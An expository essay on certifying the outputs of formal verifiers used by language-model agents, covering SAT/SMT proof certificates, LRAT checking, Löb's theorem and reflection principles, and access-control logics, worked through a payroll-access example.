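# Certifying trust between language-model agents and formal verifiers

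## What it means for an agent to rely on a verifier

A formal verifier is a program that decides or proves statements in a stated logic. Language-model agents have begun to use verifiers as tools. Such an agent is a large language model running in a loop, where it reads and edits files, fetches web pages and runs commands, and each result feeds into its next step. *FM Meets AI* (Beyer, Lemberger and Wachowitz) provides instruction files that help a coding agent choose among more than 60 program verifiers, run one and interpret the result. In one demonstration, a user wanted to know whether a C program handled memory safely. Without the instruction files, the agent ran the compiler's built-in run-time checks and reported that the program was safe. With them, it ran the top-ranked verifier for that type of program and reported the same. Both reports were correct, but run-time checks cover only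 the executions that someone tries, while a verifier aims to cover every possible execution.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trustworthy AI Agents Require the Integration of Large Language Models* that trustworthy agents must combine language models, which are adaptable but offer no guarantee of correctness, with formal methods, which are rigorous but hard to use. However, the verifier's guarantee applies to a formula, and how far it extends to the agent's decision depends on the steps before and after the verifier runs.

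### A contractor and a payroll database

Suppose a company's agent manages access to internal systems. A temporary block keeps all contractors off the server that holds the payroll database. A manager wants to lift the block and asks the agent whether any setting would then let a contractor read the database. The agent translates the company's access rules into logic, using four yes-or-no variables that describe a user: c (is a contractor), f (belongs to the finance group), a (holds the audit role) and r (can read payroll).

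1. ¬r ∨ f ∨ a: only the finance group and auditors can read payroll.
2. ¬c ∨ ¬f: no contractor belongs to the finance group.
3. ¬c ∨ ¬a: no contractor holds the audit role.
4. c: the user is a contractor.
5. r: the user can read payroll.

The sign ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or". Each line is a clause, a list of alternatives, at least one of which must be true. Clauses 1 to 3 are the company's rules, and clauses 4 and 5 describe the violation. The agent passes all five to a SAT solver, a program that checks whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is true. The solver returns "unsatisfiable", so the agent reports that no contractor can read the payroll database and lifts the block.

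This chain has four links: the formalisation of the question, the solver's answer, the translation of that answer back into ordinary language, and the action. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, model the first three mathematically: a language model maps a question to a formula, a solver decides the formula, and a language model turns the verdict into a sentence for the user. They treat both of the language model's steps as random maps, so the same question can yield a different formula on another run. They prove that the decoded verdict is the true answer if the formula and the decoding are faithful to the question and the solver decides correctly. The proof is only a few lines long, and nearly all the difficulty is in these two assumptions.

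Even decoding the verifier's result can go wrong. "Unsatisfiable" is good news for the payroll manager because the clauses describe a violation. If the manager had asked whether the finance group could still read payroll at the end of the month, the same result would mean that the group could not.

Solvers were answering such questions before today's agents existed. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, by Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, describes Zelkova, a tool that Amazon Web Services runs many millions of times a day. Zelkova turns an access policy into a formula that is true when at least one "allow" statement applies to a request and no "deny" statement does. A solver then determines whether, for example, a particular user can reach a particular file. Zelkova's policies are already written in a formal language, and ordinary code translates them by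 fixed rules, whereas the payroll agent starts from English and translates it with a learned component, one whose behaviour comes from training.

### Formulas, consequences and proofs

A formal language fixes which strings of symbols count as statements. In the payroll example, these are the formulas built from the four variables and the logical signs. "Contractors should not normally see payroll" can't be translated into this language because it has no way to express "normally". In logic, a model of a set of formulas is an assignment that makes all of them true, which is unrelated to a language model. If the company had forgotten rule 3, the remaining clauses would have a model in which c, r and a are true and f is false, representing a case where a contractor with the audit role reads payroll.

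A consequence relation determines which statements follow from which premises. Logicians write Γ ⊢ φ when the formula φ follows from the premises Γ. In classical propositional logic, which SAT solvers use, Γ ⊢ φ holds exactly when every assignment that makes all of Γ true also makes φ true, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algebraic Propositional Logic* (2016) sets out. This connects the solver's answer to the manager's question, because ¬c ∨ ¬r, "no contractor can read payroll", follows from rules 1 to 3 exactly when those rules together with c and r have no model.

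Classical consequence satisfies three conditions, which go back to Alfred Tarski's work in the 1920s and 1930s. In the simple form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* uses, they are:

- Reflexivity: if φ ∈ Γ, then Γ ⊢ φ. Every premise follows from the premises.
- Monotonicity: if Γ ⊢ φ and Γ ⊆ Δ, then Δ ⊢ φ. Adding premises never cancels a conclusion.
- Cut: if Γ ⊢ φ and Γ ∪ {φ} ⊢ ψ, then Γ ⊢ ψ. A conclusion can serve as a stepping stone, and whatever follows with its help already followed without it.

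Because of monotonicity, adding a fact, such as the contractor's home city, will not undo the result. Because of cut, the agent can store "no contractor can read payroll" and use it in later queries. Much ordinary reasoning lacks these properties. A court breaks monotonicity when it presumes a defendant innocent and then withdraws the presumption because of new evidence. Probable reasoning can break cut. For example, most Pennsylvania Dutch are native speakers of German, and most native speakers of German were born in Germany, but it would be a mistake to conclude that a given Pennsylvania Dutch person was probably born there. The way a language model produces text does not enforce any of the three conditions.

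A proof is a finite sequence of formulas, each of which is a premise, an axiom or the result of applying an inference rule to earlier formulas. A proof system is sound if whatever it proves from a set of premises is true in every model of those premises. It is complete if it can prove everything that is true in every such model. Engineers apply the same words to programs. A sound solver returns "unsatisfiable" only when the clauses have no model, and a complete solver always returns "unsatisfiable" in that case, given enough time. For the payroll database, unsoundness is much worse than incompleteness, because an unsound solver could expose everyone's salary, whereas an incomplete one would block the manager unnecessarily.

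### What different verifiers return

A SAT solver returns a satisfying assignment or "unsatisfiable", and according to *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016), all state-of-the-art solvers could by then also output a proof of unsatisfiability. SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers extend the method to formulas about numbers, strings and other data. Program verifiers such as Verus, which checks Rust code, use SMT solvers. The programmer supplies code and a specification, which formally states what the code must do. Verus translates both into queries and accepts a function if the SMT solver z3 returns "unsatisfiable" for every one. Philipp (2026) points out in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* that Verus checks no proofs itself, so its verdict depends on z3 and the translation. The company could use such a tool to check the code that enforces its access rules, and would get a verdict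 on each function.

A proof assistant, such as Isabelle, Lean or Rocq, checks proofs, but somebody has to supply them. Its kernel, a small part of the program, checks every step, and the assistant's soundness depends on it. The company could use a proof assistant to prove that a translation program preserves the meaning of every possible set of access rules, whereas a SAT solver checks one set at a time. If the kernel rejects a proof, the statement may still be true. Spiwack (2026), in *Are we formal proofs yet?*, places these tools at one end of a range. Fully automatic methods, at the other end, prove a limited set of properties about a limited set of programs, while a proof assistant accepts any mathematical statement but requires someone to write the proof. Coding agents have made that work easier. Spiwack had one build and verify a tiny SAT solver and ended up with a proof file of more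 than 7,000 lines, which Spiwack no longer understood.

### Why "unsatisfiable" needs a certificate

When a solver returns "satisfiable", it can also return the assignment it found. Anyone can substitute the values into the clauses and check whether each clause is true. In the payroll case, an administrator could look for the contractor with the audit role. The assignment is a certificate, which is data that a component supplies with its answer so that another program, the checker, can accept or reject the answer without repeating the search.

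"Unsatisfiable" is a claim about every assignment at once. Four variables have 16 assignments, which a patient person could try by hand. Three hundred variables have about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and no single one of them shows that the rest fail. Nor is there a known shortcut that works in general: checking whether a clause follows from a formula is a coNP-complete problem, as *DRAT Proofs of Unsatisfiability for SAT Modulo Monotonic Theories* (2024) notes, which puts it among the problems for which nobody has a method that is always fast. Solvers therefore write proofs in small steps, each of a restricted form that is easy to check. The last step is the empty clause, which has no alternatives and so can never be true. For the payroll clauses two steps are enough:

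6. ¬c ∨ ¬r, from clauses 2, 3 and 1.
7. The empty clause, from clauses 4, 5 and 6.

To check step 6, the checker assumes that it is false, which makes c and r both true. Clause 2 then makes f false and clause 3 makes a false, so clause 1 has no true alternative. In step 7, clauses 4 and 5 make c and r true, which contradicts clause 6. The checker only has to follow the clause numbers. Clause 6 is also the sentence the manager wanted.

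This asymmetry is awkward for security questions because the reassuring answer is usually the negative one. Philipp's examples include showing that a protocol has no attack and that a hardware design has no timing leak. A wrong "unsatisfiable" looks like the result everybody hoped for, whereas trying the assignment exposes a wrong "satisfiable".

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold and that nothing else in the system checks. A sound checker removes the solver from this base, but the checker itself stays in, as do the program that reads the clauses and, in the payroll example, both of the language model's translations. Proving the checker sound can move some of the trust to a kernel, but it does not eliminate trust. Philipp built a system that accepts a solver's answer only when a verified checker approves the certificate, and its trusted base still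 includes the Isabelle kernel, compilers, input-file parsers, the code that prints the verdict and the human review of specifications.

### Three questions behind one answer

When people report that a solver has "verified" an access policy, they may have settled only one of three questions: whether the verifier is right about the formula, whether the formula matches what somebody meant, and whether the action follows from the result.

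Certificates address the verifier's correctness, and the need for them is real: Philipp found wrong "unsatisfiable" answers from several solvers, z3 among them.

A certificate does not show whether the formula matches the intention. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a musician who wants band members to be able to download a new album. A language model might give each user a role and admit everyone whose role is "band member", which also lets in the members of every other band. Later checks cannot detect the mistake because they all use the same vocabulary of roles. The paper's experiments suggest that such errors are common. On 200 access-control tasks with a reference policy, a language model that wrote the policy directly produced one equivalent to the reference in 132.

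A property can also be true without ensuring what the policy's writer intended. In a policy that Backes and colleagues discuss, everybody may read a course's files, except that students may not read the exam answers. A solver would correctly confirm that students cannot read the answers, but anyone who is not a student still could. The payroll agent could make a less noticeable mistake by adding f as a separate clause. Rule 2 would then imply that there are no contractors, so the solver would return "unsatisfiable" for every question about what a contractor can do, each time with a valid certificate.

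The step to the action can fail even when the solver and the translation are both right. Rules 1 to 3 do not mention the temporary block, so the result does not depend on it. If the agent had included the block among its clauses, it would have described the current system accurately, but "unsatisfiable" might then be correct only because of the block. Lifting the block would remove the premise that supported the decision to lift it. Monotonicity guarantees that a conclusion still holds when premises are added, but not when they are removed. The contractors can also now reach everything else on that server, which the result does not cover.

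A careful reader might catch such mistakes, but by late 2026 agents were writing more than people could read. Kerner's *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a vendor of AI code review. In it, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in software delivery, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as well as human-written ones. The machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis first appeared as 17 million lines of code, and its compact version still ran to about 76,000, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

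## Stating what the agent will accept, and the limits logic sets

The payroll agent lifts the block because its SAT solver returned "unsatisfiable". To do this, it infers a fact about the company's clauses from a fact about the solver's output. Its designer should write this step down as an acceptance rule, which lets an agent conclude X when the verifier reports X. For the payroll agent, the rule might be "If the solver returns 'unsatisfiable' for a set of clauses, conclude that no assignment makes all of them true." A looser rule, such as "believe what the solver reports about access", would let the agent draw conclusions about matters the clauses don't cover.

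An agent can follow such a rule as it follows any other line of its program. Its designer may also want a proof that the rule never leads to a false conclusion, but logic limits what anyone can prove about the rule.

The general rule is "if V proves X, then X", where V is a verifier. Logicians call this statement a reflection principle when it appears in one theory (a set of axioms with inference rules) and is about the proofs of a given theory. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, use it to define trust between proof systems. T₁ trusts T₂ about a single statement φ if T₁ proves "if T₂ proves φ, then φ is true".

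### Löb's theorem

A theory of numbers can express statements about proofs because a proof is a finite string of symbols, which a number can encode. Let T be a theory whose axioms a program can list and which includes Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers. Write □φ for the arithmetical statement "some number encodes a proof of φ in T". The formula □φ → φ expresses T's trust in itself about φ, meaning that if T proves φ, then φ is true.

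This formula looks harmless, but Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. A theory can therefore trust itself only about statements that it already proves. The argument needs three facts about □, the derivability conditions:

- D1: if T proves φ, then T proves □φ. A proof is a finite object, so T can confirm it by calculation.
- D2: T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). Joining a proof of φ → ψ to a proof of φ gives a proof of ψ.
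- D3: T proves □φ → □□φ. This is D1 as a statement inside T.

It also needs a self-referential sentence. Kurt Gödel's diagonal method supplies, for any φ, a sentence L that T proves equivalent to □L → φ. In words, L states "if this sentence is provable, then φ". Each line below is a theorem of T:

1. L → (□L → φ), one half of the equivalence.
2. □(L → (□L → φ)), from 1 by D1.
3. □L → □(□L → φ), from 2 by D2.
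4. □L → (□□L → □φ), from 3 by D2.
5. □L → □□L, by D3.
6. □L → □φ, from 4 and 5.
7. □φ → φ, the assumption that T trusts itself about φ.
8. □L → φ, from 6 and 7.
9. L, from 8 and the other half of the equivalence.
10. □L, from 9 by D1.
11. φ, from 8 and 10.

If φ is the false statement 0 = 1, then □φ → φ means that T is consistent. A theory that proves its own consistency therefore proves 0 = 1. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, notes that this is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. So no consistent T can prove □φ → φ for every φ.

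*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) illustrates Löb's theorem with the Riemann hypothesis. A theory that proved even the modest claim "if the hypothesis is provable, it is true" would also prove the hypothesis itself, whether or not the hypothesis was true. A theory that already proves a statement can trivially prove the same claim about it, so the restriction matters for statements that the theory cannot prove.

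Adding the missing principles to T as axioms does not remove the limit. The new axioms justify trusting proofs in T, but the stronger theory they create, T′, does not justify trusting proofs that use those axioms.

An agent can still use the principle as a rule and accept φ once T has proved □φ. The rule is safe if T proves only true statements about what it can prove, because a proof of φ then exists. But consistency alone is not enough. If PA is consistent, so is PA with the extra axiom "PA is inconsistent", since PA cannot refute that axiom. The extended theory proves □(0 = 1), so an agent applying the rule to it would accept 0 = 1.

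### Why trust cannot run in a circle

A designer might hope to have two verifiers certify each other. Suppose T₁ and T₂ both include PA, and each proves the other's reflection principle for every statement. Let Con(T₁) be the statement "T₁ does not prove 0 = 1".

1. T₂ proves "if T₁ proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". It also proves that 0 ≠ 1, so it proves Con(T₁).
2. That proof is a finite object, so T₁ proves "T₂ proves Con(T₁)".
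3. By reflection, T₁ proves "if T₂ proves Con(T₁), then Con(T₁)".
4. T₁ therefore proves Con(T₁), and by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent.

T₂ is then inconsistent too, because it accepts whatever T₁ proves. A ring of three or more theories becomes inconsistent in the same way. Mutual trust about a single statement adds nothing, since Löb's theorem implies that both theories already prove it.

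Running two solvers on the same clauses is still a good test, because a bug in one may not occur in the other. But if verifiers are used to prove other verifiers sound, the chain of proofs must either start with a verifier that no other has proved sound or contain a circle, which proves nothing. A verifier that starts the chain belongs to the trusted base. Löb's theorem does not prevent a proof assistant from verifying that its own kernel's code follows the rules of its logic, because that is a statement about a program and does not imply that the rules are sound.

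Circular reasoning can succeed when the statement is about what the agents themselves will do. *Math for AI safety* presents a theorem by Barász, Christiano and colleagues about FairBot, a program that plays a game against another program whose code it can read. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof in PA that its opponent will cooperate. Let φ be "two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other". PA can prove that if φ is provable in PA, both copies will find a proof and cooperate. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves φ, so the copies do cooperate. φ is true because the copies act on the proof. The same reasoning doesn't work for a solver's verdict, because an agent can't make a set of clauses unsatisfiable by acting on the verdict.

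### Acceptance rules that a designer can prove

One workable choice is to have the agent trust a theory weaker than the one its designer uses. ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, proves that every theorem of PA is true, so a designer who reasons in ZFC can let an agent accept any theorem of PA. This approach still assumes that ZFC is sound, and it lets a reasoner trust only theories weaker than its own. In a tower of theories where each level adds the axiom that the one below is consistent, an agent at level n can therefore start a chain of at most n handovers, because each successor must use a lower level.

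Christiano and colleagues point out that ZFC can also prove the consistency of any finite set of its own axioms, and every proof uses only finitely many. But it cannot prove the single statement that all these finite sets are consistent, because that would prove the consistency of ZFC itself.

A designer can instead restrict the agent to accepting statements that a single counterexample would refute, where checking a proposed counterexample takes a finite calculation. Examples are "these clauses have no satisfying assignment" and "no run of this program reaches an error state". If the verifier's theory proved a false statement of this form, a counterexample would exist. The theory, if it includes basic arithmetic, could confirm the counterexample by calculation and so would also prove the statement's negation. The agent therefore needs to assume only that the theory is consistent. "This program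 eventually finishes" does not have this form. The theory that adds "PA is inconsistent" to PA proves that a search for a contradiction in PA will finish, although the search runs forever if PA is consistent. The agent would have to refuse such theorems or make a stronger assumption. The restriction weakens the assumption but does not make it provable in the verifier's own theory, because Löb's theorem applies to each statement separately.

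Limiting the length of proofs does allow a kind of self-trust. For a fixed k, T can prove "if φ has a proof in T of at most k symbols, then φ" by checking every candidate proof. The number of candidates grows exponentially with k, so this method is useless for realistic proofs. Critch shows that a form of Löb's theorem applies again when k is a variable. Under conditions on how fast the length limit grows, a theory that proves the principle for all k at once also proves the statements themselves for all sufficiently large k.

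For the payroll agent, the best choice is usually to prove one particular checker sound. The theorem is that for every set of clauses C and certificate p, if the checker accepts p for C, then C has no model. This is an ordinary statement about a short program, and a proof assistant can prove it because its logic is much stronger than the checker's. When the checker accepts a certificate for C, the agent can then apply the theorem to conclude that C has no model. Such machine-checked theorems exist for several SAT checkers, but each covers a single checker, certificate format and type of claim. The agent must also assume that the program it runs is the one in the theorem.

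### Agents that act on proofs

In a 2013 manuscript on self-modifying AI, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered an agent that acts only when it has proved that the action will achieve its goal. The agent wants to build a successor that follows the same rule and reasons in the same theory. It can prove that the successor will act only after proving that the action achieves the goal. To conclude that the action will achieve the goal, it needs the reflection principle for its own theory, but Löb's theorem rules that out. They called this the Löbian obstacle.

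They also found ways around it, but these have drawbacks. One uses an infinite sequence of theories, each of which trusts the next on a condition such as "the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF", a standard set theory. Each theory can confirm the condition for any particular n but not for all n, which stops the sequence from proving its own consistency. However, the first theory in the sequence proves that ZF is inconsistent, which is an odd belief for an agent to have.

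*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) begins with a simpler case. A machine is allowed to take some action once it has established a sentence A. Its assistant, which reasons in the same formal system, reports a proof of A. The machine can then conclude that A is provable but cannot infer A, so it has to fetch the proof and check it line by line, even though the outcome is already known. Letting "A is provable" license any action that A licenses solves this problem but fails in two other cases. In the first, the machine has proved only "A, or A is provable" and may be unable to establish either half. In the second, it proves that A(n) is provable for every n but cannot prove that A(n) holds for every n.

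Weaver's solution adds a predicate, "assertible", for sentences that have a perfect rational justification. One axiom, capture, allows the step from A to "A is assertible". Weaver leaves out the reverse step and uses intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every statement is either true or false. The resulting system proves that all its own theorems are assertible. Weaver then adds a "box rule", which says that whenever A licenses an action, "A is assertible" licenses it too. In both difficult cases, the machine can now derive that the sentence it needs is assertible, so it may act.

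Weaver's system permits the machine to act as if A were true but never lets it infer A. The system has to omit both the reverse step and the assumption that every statement is true or false. Let L be the sentence "L is not assertible". Capture refutes L, since L would imply both that it is assertible and that it is not. With the reverse step, the system would then prove a contradiction, and with the assumption that every statement is true or false, it would prove that a contradiction is assertible. Weaver proves that no false statement of arithmetic is assertible in the system, provided that its starting axioms are true. If they include "PA is inconsistent", the system proves that 0 = 1 is assertible, and the box rule would permit any action that 0 = 1 would permit. The designer still has to assume soundness, and the permission to act now depends on that assumption.

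Building a successor that acts on its own is harder, because the first agent must approve judgements the successor has not yet made. Weaver gives a construction based on numbers with no definite value and describes it as nonstandard. A simpler option is to let the successor prove theorems but not act. Language-model agents already use verifiers this way.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) applies Löb's theorem to logics of knowledge and belief. The proof above works for any operator that satisfies D1 to D3, as long as the language contains the sentence L. Let Kφ mean "the agent knows φ". In S4 and S5, two standard logics of knowledge, K satisfies all three conditions, and D3 becomes "if the agent knows φ, it knows that it knows φ". These logics also have the axiom Kφ → φ, since knowledge must be true. Löb's theorem then implies that the agent knows every sentence,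 including false ones.

Ahrenbach's "Löb-safe" logics drop D3 for both knowledge and belief. An agent can then know something without knowing that it knows it, so a software agent that had established X could not always add "I have established X" to its list of known facts. Even without D3, the logic of knowledge is inconsistent if the language allows self-reference, because the language can then contain a sentence k that is equivalent to ¬Kk. If Kk held, k would be true, and so Kk would be false. The logic therefore proves ¬Kk, which is equivalent to k. By D1 it also proves Kk, a contradiction. This argument does not use D3. A designer who wants both Kφ → φ and D1 therefore has to restrict self-reference. The payroll agent's four-variable language already does so, since it cannot express a sentence about its own provability.

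Löb's theorem concerns formal theories and does not apply directly to a language model, which has no fixed axioms or rules and no provability predicate that satisfies D1 to D3. Even *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) states the theorem for formal theories. A related argument does apply to programs. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) considers an AI system that judges whether programs always halt, and constructs a program that loops forever if the system declares that this program always halts. A system that never makes false claims cannot declare this, so the program does halt, and a person who trusts the system can work that out. But the argument assumes that the system never makes false claims, and language models do.

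### Verifiers with different logics

So far, φ has meant the same sentence to the agent and the verifier. If their logics differ, the acceptance rule becomes "if V proves t(φ), then φ", where t is a translation. A translation preserves consequence if t(φ) follows from t(Γ) whenever φ follows from premises Γ. It reflects consequence if φ follows from Γ whenever t(φ) follows from t(Γ). The agent needs a translation that reflects consequence to use the verifier's proofs. If the translation doesn't preserve consequence, the verifier may fail to prove t(φ) from t(Γ) even when φ follows from Γ.

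Goguen and Burstall's theory of institutions gives a general way to check both. An institution describes a logic by its vocabularies, sentences, models and the relation that determines which sentences are true in which models. A link between two logics translates each source sentence φ into a target sentence t(φ) and maps each target model back to a source model, so that t(φ) is true in a target model exactly when φ is true in the corresponding source model. Such a link preserves consequence. It also reflects consequence if every source model corresponds to some target model, because then no counterexample is lost. A translator that represents unlimited whole numbers as 8-bit numbers loses every model in which a counter exceeds 255, so the verifier can "prove" that no counter ever does.

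Dedukti is a logical framework in which users describe the statements and rules of a logic in Dedukti's language, so that a single program can check proofs from several proof assistants. These descriptions become part of the trusted base. A theorem can move to another assistant only if that assistant accepts every principle the proof uses. For example, a proof that relies on "φ or not φ" may have no counterpart in a constructive logic.

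A common word such as "not" can break a translation. Suppose the company keeps its directory as a logic program with two lines:

- auditor(ana).
- blocked(x) if not auditor(x).

The program derives blocked(ben) because it cannot derive auditor(ben). Logic programmers call this negation as failure. If the agent translates "not" as the classical ¬, the premises become auditor(ana) and ∀x (¬auditor(x) → blocked(x)). Then blocked(ben) no longer follows, because the premises have a model in which Ben is an auditor and is not blocked. The original program depends on the unstated assumption that the directory lists every auditor.

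The agent can restore the theorem by adding the premises "only Ana is an auditor" and "Ben is not Ana". But if the company later makes Ben an auditor, the classical premises contradict each other, while the logic program stops deriving blocked(ben). The agent therefore has to replace the first premise whenever the directory changes.

### Recording a verdict without believing it

An agent often needs to store a verdict before deciding whether to rely on it, and access-control logic has a notation for this. *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems* (Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, 1993) introduced a logic of principals, which are sources of statements, such as users, machines and cryptographic keys. The formula "A says s" records that principal A makes statement s, but the logic has no rule for inferring s from it. A principal's statements are closed under logical consequence, so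 if A says s and A says that s implies t, then A says t. Every principal also says every theorem of the logic.

That step needs an extra premise, "A controls s", which is short for (A says s) → s. In the payroll example, let u be "clauses 1 to 5 have no model":

1. Solver says u.
2. Solver controls u.
3. Therefore u.

Without line 2, the agent has only a record of the verdict. Line 2 has the form of a reflection principle, but the designer states it as an assumption about a named source and a named statement. An auditor can read the "controls" premises as a list of whom the agent trusts and about what.

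Abadi's *Calculi for Access Control* gives an example of how narrow such trust can be. Principal B controls whether it is good to delete file 1, and has authorised A to speak for B. A then says that it is good to delete files 1 and 2. The logic yields permission to delete only file 1, because no premise gives B control over file 2. Similarly, if a program around the solver reported "the clauses have no model, and it is safe to lift the block", the agent above could not conclude that lifting the block was safe.

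In access control, a "controls" premise is often a policy choice. If a file's owner says that the server should delete it, the server's acceptance of that statement is enough to authorize the deletion. With a solver, the premise is a factual assumption that may be false, as it was for the wrong "unsatisfiable" answers that Philipp found. A soundness theorem for a checker can replace the assumption with a proved statement.

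Small changes to the axioms can also have large effects. One example is adding s → (A says s), which means that every principal says whatever is true. Abadi shows that in classical logic this leads to (A says s) → (s ∨ A says false). If A says s but s is false, then ¬s is true, so A also says ¬s and therefore says a contradiction. One wrong verdict from a solver would then count as the solver saying everything, including every other statement it controls. This argument fails in intuitionistic logic because it assumes that either s or ¬s holds. Abadi accepts the axiom in an intuitionistic logic, and Weaver's capture axiom avoids paradox for a similar reason. Such a logic does not require a special prover. *Automating Access Control Logics in Simple Type Theory with LEO-II* (2009) translates "A says s" into the formula □(A ∨ s) of the modal logic S4, where □ means "necessarily", and passes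 the result to a general theorem prover.

A rule that treats silence as approval needs particular care. In *Distributed Autoepistemic Logic* (2023), a principal can grant B access to a resource unless C denies it. This rule treats the absence of a denial as a negation, much as the directory program does. An agent with the rule "proceed unless the verifier reports a violation" would also proceed when the verifier ran out of time.

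Trust can also spread through delegation. In an example from *Belief Semantics of Authorization Logic* (2013), a print server lets a user speak for it, so anything the user says counts as said by the server. If a program that runs a solver spoke for the solver in this sense, any wrong output caused by a bug in the program would count as the solver's own. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a framework for authorising AI agents, includes this unconditional form and narrower ones, which can limit a delegation to certain facts, cap how many times agents pass it on, or require approval from several principals. An agent could use the last of these to require that two of three solvers agree before it accepts an answer without a certificate. This would catch a bug in one solver, but not a mistake in the formula that all three received.

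## Checking a solver's answer with a certificate

Even if the payroll agent requires two of three solvers to agree, it still relies on large programs that nobody has proved sound. If it instead accepts an answer only when a sound checker approves the certificate, a solver bug can leave the agent without an answer but can't make it accept a wrong one.

### Evidence from an untrusted producer

An application sometimes needs to run its own code inside the core of an operating system, where a mistake can crash the whole machine. Necula and Lee, in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996), let the operating system accept such code from an untrusted source if a formal proof of its safety came with it. Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), describes the general method:

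1. The host publishes a safety policy, for example which memory addresses foreign code may read.
2. The producer derives a formula from its code and the policy. If the formula is true, the code is safe.
3. The producer proves the formula and sends the proof along with the code.
4. The host derives the formula again from the code it received and checks that the proof establishes that formula.
5. If the check succeeds, the host runs the code without any further checks.

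Because the host derives the formula itself, tampering with the code in transit does no harm. The proof usually won't fit the formula derived from the changed code, and if it does, the changed code is safe too. The host has to trust its policy, the program that derives the formula and the proof checker, whose core takes a couple of pages of code. In one experiment, network packet filters in this form ran ten times faster than equivalent filters in a popular interpreted language. Finding the proofs was the hard part. Necula doubted that program verification would scale to realistic programs and hoped compilers would one day generate the proofs.

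*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) applies the same principle to algorithms in general. A conventional program takes an input x and returns an output y. A certifying program also returns a witness w, and a checker accepts x, y and w only if w proves that y is correct for x. One example in the paper is a program that decides whether two colours are enough to colour the points of a network so that every link joins different colours. If two colours are enough, the witness is such a colouring. Otherwise, the witness is a closed loop with an odd number of links, since colours cannot alternate all the way around such a loop. The program's author needs a theorem guaranteeing that one of these witnesses always exists, but a user can check a witness without it.

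An accepted witness applies to only one input, and the same program may fail on the next. The checker must also compare the output with the original input. If it checked only whether the output was in order, a sorting program that returned "1, 2, 3" for every list would pass.

### A refutation by hand

Each step of the payroll certificate named the clauses that justified it. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* introduced LRAT, a format that records these clause numbers as hints. Here is a small set of clauses with no model:

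1. x ∨ y
2. x ∨ ¬y
3. ¬x ∨ y
4. ¬x ∨ ¬y

The certificate has two steps:

5. x, with hints 1, 2.
6. The empty clause, with hints 5, 3, 4.

In the file, 1 stands for x, 2 stands for y and 0 ends a list, so these steps are the lines `5 1 0 1 2 0` and `6 0 5 3 4 0`.

To check step 5, the checker assumes that x is false. Clause 1 then requires y to be true, which makes clause 2 false because x and ¬y are both false. This contradiction shows that x follows from the clauses, so the checker adds it as clause 5. Step 6 needs no assumption. Clause 5 makes x true, clause 3 then makes y true, and clause 4 is therefore false. This means no assignment of truth values can satisfy the original clauses.

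The checker never has to search. For each hint, it reads one clause and finds the alternatives that are not yet false. Before the last hint, exactly one alternative must remain each time, and the checker makes it true. At the last hint, every alternative must already be false. A wrong hint can only lead to a rejection. For example, if step 5 had hints 1 and 3 instead, the checker would reject it because clause 3 is already true when x is false.

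The older DRAT format has no hints, so a checker must find the justifying clauses itself and may have to work through thousands of forced values for a single step. With LRAT, an unverified program can do this search once and write down the hints. The final checker is then simple enough to verify, and *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* presents two verified versions. On the same 68,667-clause part of a large mathematical proof, the version built in the proof assistant Coq (now Rocq) took 8 minutes and 25 seconds, and the version built in the theorem prover ACL2 took under 9 seconds. The correctness theorem for the Coq version holds for every possible certificate, so it requires no assumptions about the programs that wrote the hints.

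LRAT also allows a step to add a clause that does not follow from the earlier ones. For example, a solver may introduce a new variable z and add the clause z. If the earlier clauses had a model, they still have one in which z is true, so a later empty clause still proves that the original clauses have no model. But the clauses between that step and the empty clause may not follow from the original ones. An agent that wants to store an intermediate clause as a fact, as the payroll agent might with "no contractor can read payroll", must first confirm that no such step comes before it.

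### What SMT certificates add

An SMT solver contains a SAT solver that treats a statement such as x > 0 as a yes-or-no variable. Other parts of the program supply clauses that hold because of what the statements mean, such as ¬(x > 0) ∨ ¬(x < 0). A SAT checker cannot confirm these, so the certificate has to justify them in other ways:

- Arithmetic: the clause ¬(x + 2y ≤ 3) ∨ ¬(x ≥ 2) ∨ ¬(y ≥ 1) can come with the multipliers 1, 1 and 2. The checker multiplies the three inequalities by them and adds the results, which gives 0 ≤ −1. The inequalities therefore cannot all hold.
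- Equality: if a = b and p(a) is true, then p(b) is true. The certificate spells out the chain of equalities.
- Quantifier instances: from "no contractor holds the audit role", the solver may derive a statement about Ben. Choosing a useful instance is hard, but checking one takes only a substitution.
- Rewriting: solvers simplify formulas before they start. The certificate records each change, and the checker confirms that the old and new forms are equivalent.

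A step like the one that added z is no longer safe. Suppose the clauses include x < 3 and never mention x > 5. A SAT checker would treat x > 5 as a new variable and allow it as a clause, but no number satisfies both x < 3 and x > 5. The SMT format in Philipp's system has all the justifications above but excludes such steps, and it introduces new symbols only through definitions.

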